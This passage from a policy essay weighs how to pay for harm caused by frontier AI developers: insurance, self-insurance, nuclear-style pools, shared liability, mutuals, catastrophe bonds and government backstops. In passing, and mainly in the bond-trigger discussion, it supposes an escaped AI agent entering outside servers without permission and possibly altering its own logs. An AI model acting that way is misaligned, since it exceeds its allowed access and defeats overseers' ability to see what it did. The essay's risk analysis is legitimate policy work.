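| $50 million | Developers can comply if an insurer accepts them | Rich developers need no insurer, so none inspects them |
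| $1 billion | Probably a ban on everyone | Rich developers continue and small ones stop |
| $50 billion | A ban on everyone | Only the very richest continue |

Some people would welcome such a ban, perhaps arguing that outsiders should not have to bear a risk that no insurer will accept. This argument is persuasive for catastrophes, because the victims would be largely uncompensated. It is weaker for smaller losses, because insurers also refuse risks they cannot measure, and some of those risks may be low.

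#### Who can do without an insurer?

Letting developers use their own money avoids an accidental ban, but it helps the rich ones most. Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, according to figures from its filing quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. A $2 billion requirement would take about 1.5 per cent of that. A new developer with $100 million could not meet the requirement, even if it only wanted to run a few tests on a separate network.

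A developer's cash today may also be gone when victims need it. Anthropic had committed to spending around $450 billion on cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes, and it cannot cancel most of those contracts. A regulator that accepts self-insurance should therefore look at a developer's commitments as well as its cash, or require the developer to set aside some money that only victims can claim. A captive insurer does not solve the problem if its only money comes from its parent.

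Limiting the developer's activity to match the available cover would be fairer. American space launch law already lowers its insurance requirement if companies cannot buy enough at a reasonable price. An AI law could do the same but also restrict what the developer may do. If a developer could find only $100 million of cover, for example, the regulator might allow cyber tests on a separate network and refuse tests with internet access. The developer could keep working, and outsiders would not face a large uninsured risk.

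#### When a small policy helps

A policy that covers only a fraction of the possible loss can still be useful, because an outside insurer has examined the risk and stands to lose money if it misjudged it. Insurers of AI often run simulated tests to see how likely a system is to make errors, which Hindustan Times describes as a de facto audit. It also reports that insurers sell such policies to large developers as a way to reassure regulators and investors.

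That reassurance may be worth little. At the prices Trout found, 6 to 10 per cent of the limit, a $50 million policy would bring in $3 million to $5 million a year, and the insurer has to pay claims and make a profit out of that. It will not spend months studying how a catastrophe might happen if the most it can lose is $50 million. A regulator should give credit for a small policy only under these conditions:

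- The policy covers the activity that caused the incident. A test of a chatbot's accuracy reveals nothing about an open connection.
- The insurer keeps a large share of the risk instead of passing nearly all of it to others.
- The regulator can read what the insurer's engineers found, including any faults they asked the developer to fix.

If a developer cannot meet these conditions, the regulator would do better to order an audit directly.

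### Will the market grow?

Optimists expect AI insurance to develop as cyber insurance did. The first cyber policies appeared in the late 1990s with narrow terms and low limits. General insurers then excluded digital losses from their ordinary policies, and specialists sold separate cover. Large data breaches between 2013 and 2017 gave insurers better data, and annual premiums soon reached several billion dollars. AI insurance is already at the stage of exclusions and small specialist policies.

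Businesses in general want insurance against AI threats. CSIS reports that in a Geneva Association survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers, more than 90 per cent wanted this cover, and over two-thirds would pay at least 10 per cent more for it. The survey did not measure demand from frontier developers in particular. Some of the insurance industry's enthusiasm is also for insuring data centres, which is a different product. Aon was referring to data centres when it described "the insurance market's biggest ever opportunity", and insurers can cover them much as they cover other buildings and equipment.

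The market may grow only after serious harm. Swift (2026), in *Large losses likely before AI becomes stand-alone insurance class*, reports that existing policies will probably have to absorb a few large AI losses first. Those losses would give insurers the data they lack, but would not help a regulator that wants to prevent them. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and a regulator facing incidents like those of 2026 cannot wait that long. The mandatory incident reports that Schwarcz and Wolff favour could help the AI insurance market mature faster.

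Sceptics doubt that the insurance market will ever grow to cover the largest risks. CSIS argues that a data breach usually stays inside one organisation, while a fault in a popular model could affect thousands. But some cyber incidents have also hit many companies at once, including NotPetya and the CrowdStrike software failure of 2024, which CSIS itself mentions. Cyber insurers survived such events partly by limiting what each policy pays and by excluding the worst losses. AI insurers will probably do the same, so customers may be offered many more policies, none of which covers a catastrophe.

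Both sides could therefore be right about different losses. Cover for a single escaped agent could plausibly grow from tens of millions of dollars to several hundred million within a few years, especially if courts clarify who is liable and developers let insurers inspect their tests. But no plausible growth in private insurance would cover a pandemic on the scale of the coronavirus, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, about 120 times all the cash and short-term investments Anthropic held in June 2026.

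## What could stand in for missing insurance?

If insurers will not cover a developer's largest possible losses, then the developer, its rivals, investors or taxpayers must compensate victims, or the victims will bear the losses themselves. A regulator could demand some of these substitutes for insurance from one developer after an incident, while others need a law that binds the whole industry beforehand. Most also include a hidden subsidy, because someone bears part of the developer's risk without charging for it.

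### The developer's own money

Self-insurance is the easiest substitute to impose after an incident, because the regulator only has to check the developer's accounts and make it set money aside. But the developer has reason to guard against losses only up to the value of its assets, and victims subsidise it by bearing any losses beyond that.

A captive (an insurer the developer owns) adds little unless it buys reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes captives that keep the smaller, more frequent losses and buy outside cover for the larger ones. For example, a captive might pay the first $300 million of a loss and a reinsurer the next $200 million. Victims could then claim up to $500 million, and the reinsurer would have a reason to inspect the developer's tests. But the captive has to buy that $200 million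 of cover in the same market where the developer couldn't find enough insurance.

### Rivals' money

#### The American nuclear pool

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 makes American reactor owners pay for each other's accidents. The amounts below come from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

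1. The owner of each site buys $500 million of private insurance, the most that American Nuclear Insurers offers for one site.
2. If the damage exceeds that sum, every reactor in the pool owes an equal share of the excess, up to about $158 million. This is a retrospective premium, which owners pay only after an accident. With 95 reactors, it can raise about $15 billion.
3. If that may not be enough, a surcharge of up to 5 per cent brings the total to about $16.3 billion.
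4. The owners' liability ends there. Congress then decides whether to pay more, and the Act names no source for the money.

The 95 reactors in the pool include one in California that has closed. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026) counts 94 licensed reactors at 54 sites.

Sites with one reactor paid an average of $1.1 million for the private insurance in 2025, about 0.2 per cent of the limit. Smaller AI policies seem to cost 6 to 10 per cent of their limits a year, and at that rate $500 million of cover would cost $30 million to $50 million a year.

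After a severe release, owners also have to give up most of their legal defences, so victims have less to prove and can get money faster, at least from the insurers. During the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers had money ready for families by the time Pennsylvania's governor recommended that some of them leave. The insurers eventually paid about $71 million, although the last lawsuit didn't end until 2003. The retrospective premiums would arrive more slowly, because owners owe at most $24.7 million a year for each reactor and would need more than six years to pay the full share. This part of the scheme is untested because no accident has caused more damage than the first layer could cover.

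The main subsidy comes from the cap on liability. The 2011 Fukushima disaster involved three reactors and caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. Liability for a similar American accident would be capped at $47.8 billion, leaving victims or taxpayers to cover at least $42 billion. Supporters reply that victims are assured of money they might not get through an ordinary lawsuit.

The equal shares do little to reward care. If an accident cost the pool $9.5 billion, the owner of the reactor that caused it would owe $100 million, the same as the owner of a well-run reactor 2,000 miles away. Reactor owners have other reasons to avoid a meltdown, including the loss of the plant, but an AI developer could cause a disaster elsewhere and still have all its data centres.

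#### A pool of five developers

Suppose a law made five frontier developers buy $500 million of insurance each and owe up to $2 billion each if any of them caused a loss above $500 million.

| Damage to outsiders | Paid by insurance | Paid by each developer | Unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400,000 | $400,000 | Nothing | Nothing |
| $5.5 billion | $500 million | $1 billion | Nothing |
| $30 billion | $500 million | $2 billion | $19.5 billion |

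The pool could pay for a severe accident but not for a catastrophe. It would also be much less reliable than the nuclear pool, which loses about 1 per cent of its money if an owner defaults on one reactor's share. The developers' pool would lose 20 per cent if one of its five members defaulted, and the developer that caused the accident is the most likely to default.

A pool funded by the other developers might fall short if several of them fail at the same time. Suppose the responsible developer is bankrupt, and each of its four rivals has a one-in-four chance of being unable to pay. If the rivals' failures are independent, there is about a 5 per cent chance that the pool collects no more than one share. If all four would fail together in the same panic, there is a 25 per cent chance that it collects nothing. With 94 independent payers and the same odds, the pool would almost certainly collect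 more than half of what they owed.

AI developers' fortunes are probably linked. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, expect an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island to hurt every frontier developer, not just the one responsible. Governments might also suspend similar models at other companies, because the breaches of 2026 showed that several developers can have the same weakness. A loss of public trust could hurt reactor owners as a group too, and some own several reactors, but their customers would still need electricity.

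Collateral would make the pool more reliable. If tying up money costs 4 per cent a year, posting $2 billion of collateral would cost each developer $80 million a year. A surety bond could secure the same promise for less, if a surety would issue one that large.

Copying the nuclear cap could make the richest developers less careful. In June 2026, Anthropic had enough cash and short-term investments to pay for a $30 billion accident by itself, but under a capped pool it would owe only $2 billion. Trout favours a much higher cap, which would avoid this problem, but suggests that raising it far beyond $200 billion would make developers do less rather than take more care. A low cap makes sense only for companies that could not have paid more anyway.

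A regulator could not create such a pool in response to one developer's incident. That developer's rivals would never have agreed to pay, and a law that charged them for an accident that had already happened would probably face a challenge in court.

#### Making rivals pay only what is left

Friedman proposes shared residual liability, under which the responsible developer would normally pay everything it could before its rivals paid anything. This avoids the problem of the low cap. Friedman bases the proposal on the associations through which American insurers pay the claims of a bankrupt member.

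Suppose a developer causes $50 billion of damage and can pay $20 billion. The other four developers owe the remaining $30 billion, in proportion to how risky each is. If their shares were 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, they would pay $12 billion, $9 billion, $6 billion and $3 billion.

The main claimed benefit is that rivals would watch each other. Suppose the chance of this accident is 1 in 1,000 each year, so the rivals expect to lose $30 million a year between them. An audit that costs $8 million and halves the risk would save them $15 million. The developer with the largest share would save only $6 million, so it would not pay for the audit alone, but the four would gain by splitting the cost. Friedman also expects developers to share tools for detecting dangerous behaviour in models, because each would benefit when a rival became safer.

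There is no direct evidence that frontier developers would do this. They would need access to each other's logs and test networks, and OpenAI limited what even METR and Redwood could examine after the attack on Hugging Face. A law would therefore have to give an independent inspector that access. The law would also need clear liability rules, since rivals have little to fear if courts seldom hold the first developer liable, as Friedman acknowledges.

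One objection is that the scheme makes careful developers pay for careless ones. Friedman would address this by basing each developer's share on risk, using a formula that might include computing power, model size and AI revenue. But these mostly measure a developer's size, so a developer that moved its cyber tests to a physically separate network would still owe as much as before. Using audit results would be fairer, though developers would then dispute their scores.

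A developer might also take less care if it expected its rivals to pay for harm it caused. Making it spend all its own money first reduces this risk. But Friedman worries that bankrupting a developer close to a safety breakthrough could do more harm than good, and considers having rivals start paying earlier, perhaps through loans. That would rescue the company that caused the disaster. It might be better to let the developer go bankrupt while a court keeps its safety staff working and controls who buys its models.

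Cooperation on safety could also become collusion. Five rivals that meet to discuss dangerous tests could agree on prices or release dates, or write standards that no new company can afford to meet. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably be legal under American competition law, which weighs an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but suggests an explicit exemption to remove doubt. The exemption should cover incident details, test results and repairs, but no commercial information. A regulator should attend the meetings, because rivals who have to pay for each other's disasters share an interest in defeating victims' claims, and perhaps in keeping near misses quiet.

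#### An industry mutual

Developers could instead own an insurer together, an arrangement called a mutual. Trout and colleagues consider a mutual promising because it could pay for safety research that no member would fund alone, and inspect its members without depending on any one of them. They do not expect ordinary insurers to provide most of the money for catastrophes.

Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the nuclear industry's mutual insurer, is backed by stronger promises than the hypothetical pool of five. According to the rating agency AM Best, the mutual can demand ten times a member's annual premium after large losses. It has never done so. Members must have a good credit rating or provide collateral.

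If five AI developers each paid $50 million a year, a similar mutual would hold $2.5 billion after ten years without a claim, ignoring interest and expenses. It could then demand another $2.5 billion from its members, but collecting that money would depend on the same five rivals.

The nuclear precedent is also less relevant than it looks because the mutual mainly insures its members' own plants, including site cleanup after an accident, rather than harm to outsiders. Developers might be less willing to pay for inspections that mostly protect outsiders, unless the law made them liable for the harm.

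If a mutual already existed, a regulator could make membership a condition of resuming tests after an incident. The members might refuse to admit the developer because its repairs were poor or because they wanted to shut out a competitor, so the regulator would need to hear an appeal against the refusal.

### Investors' money

Catastrophe bonds would bring in money from people with no connection to AI development. Insurers already use them for hurricanes and earthquakes. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes a version for AI:

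1. The developer sets up a special-purpose company, a separate company that exists only to hold the money.
2. Investors buy the company's bonds, and it keeps their money in safe assets as collateral.
3. The developer pays the investors a coupon, a regular payment that works like an insurance premium.
4. If a defined catastrophe (the trigger) occurs, the company releases some or all of the collateral to pay for the harm, and the investors lose it.
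5. If no catastrophe occurs before the bond ends, the investors get their money back.

The victims would not have to rely on a bankrupt developer or insurer, because the money would already be there. But it would be expensive. AI Frontiers assumes that investors would expect to lose 2 per cent of their money a year and would want an extra four to six times that amount for taking an uncertain risk. The coupon would then be

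2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%.

A developer would pay $10 million to $14 million a year for a bond that provides $100 million of cover, although the average loss would be only $2 million. A rich developer would do better to set aside $100 million of its own money, so it would probably buy the bond only if the law required it.

AI Frontiers estimates that if five developers each paid about $10 million, bonds could provide $350 million to $500 million of cover, and that the market might reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years. These figures rest on its assumptions about prices and budgets, because nobody has sold such a bond. Even $5 billion would pay for only a sixth of a $30 billion loss.

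To reward care, AI Frontiers would add a surcharge, based on an independent index of each developer's safety, to the bond's coupon. The index does not exist yet. Trout and colleagues doubt that investors could judge the risk without it, because developers know so much more than investors do. A bond therefore still needs the audits and risk assessments that an insurer would want. Catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5 per cent of the cover even in cyber insurance, where there is far more data than for AI.

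#### Can anyone define the trigger?

A hurricane bond can use measured wind speed as its trigger. AI Frontiers considers three types of trigger for AI: a court decision, a measurable event and total losses across the industry. The examples in the table are invented.

| Trigger | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| A court orders the developer to pay more than $500 million | Shows who was responsible | Victims may wait for years |
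| An agent enters outside servers without permission | Could release money within days | Would also fire for the $400,000 outage, and the agent may have altered its logs |
| A power grid fails for 24 hours because of an AI system | Everyone can see the failure | The cause may be hard to prove |
| AI causes more than $10 billion of losses across the industry | Nobody has to blame one developer | Someone must decide which losses count, and a careless developer's rivals share the cost |

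Using both a measurable event and a court ruling might work better. AI Frontiers suggests that the event could freeze the collateral, which would be paid out once a court confirmed who was liable. This would protect the money from the developer's other creditors, but victims would still have to wait for it.

Leung and colleagues say that catastrophe bonds for AI have not formed because there is no accepted trigger for payouts. They consider a failure of one model that harms many businesses at once, and an outage or the model's withdrawal might be a poor guide to the losses. A trigger for an escaped agent would be even harder to define, because the damage depends on what the agent reaches.

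Another design, the AI risk bond, would let each developer write its own trigger and have independent auditors rate the bond. Investors are supposed to demand a higher coupon if the trigger is badly written. This might discourage vague triggers but not narrow ones, because investors like a trigger that seldom fires. At AI Frontiers' prices, a developer that narrowed its trigger until the expected loss fell from 2 to 0.5 per cent would cut its coupon from 10–14 per cent to 2.5–3.5 per cent. The developer would look safer although its risk of causing harm had not changed, and its victims would lose most of their protection. A regulator would therefore have to approve the trigger.

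#### Would investors accept the risk?

Catastrophe bonds appeal to investors partly because a hurricane rarely makes the stock market fall. An AI disaster probably would. Suppose an investor has $90 million in shares and $10 million in catastrophe bonds. A hurricane that wiped out the bonds would cost the investor $10 million, while an AI disaster that also made shares fall by 20 per cent would cost $28 million.

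This is a serious problem because so much of the market depends on AI. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that leading AI-related companies produced about three-quarters of the returns on the S&P 500, the main index of large American shares, after ChatGPT's launch. AI Frontiers suggests that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares, though they would probably ask for a higher coupon to cover the cost.

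AI Frontiers also argues that if nobody bought the bonds at plausible prices, that would suggest the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. The lack of buyers could equally mean that investors distrusted the trigger or already owned too many technology shares. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) suggests that very large AI incidents may prompt a market for such bonds, but that market would come too late to compensate the first victims.

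After an incident, a regulator could in principle require one developer to issue a bond to cover future harm. The developer would have to pay a high coupon and might find no buyers. Until investors have accepted a trigger and a safety index, requiring the bond would have the same effect as requiring insurance that nobody sells.

### Taxpayers' money

A government backstop pays for losses above what the industry can cover. It has the most money behind it, but Leung and colleagues rate it the worst of their options for moral hazard. They recommend that the companies bear part of every loss.

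Governments may end up paying even without a formal scheme, because they can hardly refuse to help after a disaster. Developers then get the protection for free. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that taxpayers will have to pay $100 billion, the average cost is $100 million a year. Split equally among five developers that pay no fee, this is a hidden subsidy of $20 million a year each. A backstop agreed in advance would let the government charge for the risk, ideally through a fee that falls when a developer becomes safer, as in Trout's scheme for uninsurable risks. Trout and colleagues add that the government could demand better security and more openness in return.

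American schemes differ in how much they charge. Trout and colleagues describe the federal terrorism insurance programme as a "straight subsidy" and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard. They say the nuclear scheme has earned the government a modest profit, but it may still be subsidised, since one accident could cost far more than decades of fees. Reactors below 100 megawatts are explicitly subsidised. Their owners need at most $74 million of insurance, and the federal government pays for damage above the required cover, up to a total of $560 million. A similar rule would help small AI developers compete, but at taxpayers' expense.

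The terrorism programme also shows why a backstop might be worth its cost. After the attacks of September 2001, insurers excluded terrorism from many policies. Airlines and builders could no longer meet requirements to be insured, which grounded flights and stopped large construction projects. Insurers became confident enough to return once the federal programme was in place. If a law required frontier developers to carry insurance, a disaster at one of them could leave all the others without cover and therefore unable to operate legally. A backstop could prevent this, provided the legislature had agreed its terms beforehand. Otherwise officials would have to negotiate during the crisis, when developers could most easily demand a rescue without conditions.

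### What a regulator could demand after one incident

The table concerns money for future harm, not for the incident that prompted the regulator's demand.

| Substitute | Who pays for a catastrophe, and when | Hidden subsidy | Possible after one developer's incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-insurance | The developer, after the harm | Victims bear what it cannot pay | Yes |
| Captive | The developer in advance; a reinsurer after the harm, if there is one | Victims bear losses above its funds | Yes |
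| Catastrophe bond | Investors, who put up the money in advance | Victims bear losses that the trigger misses | Perhaps, once investors accept a trigger |
| Industry mutual | All members, partly in advance | Careful members may support careless ones | Only if the mutual already exists |
| Retrospective pool | All members, over several years after the harm | Victims or taxpayers bear losses above the cap | No, it needs an industry-wide law first |
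| Shared residual liability | The responsible developer, then its rivals | Careful rivals support careless ones | No, it needs an industry-wide law first |
| Government backstop | Taxpayers, after the industry's share runs out | Taxpayers carry the risk if the fee is too low | No, the legislature should agree the terms first |
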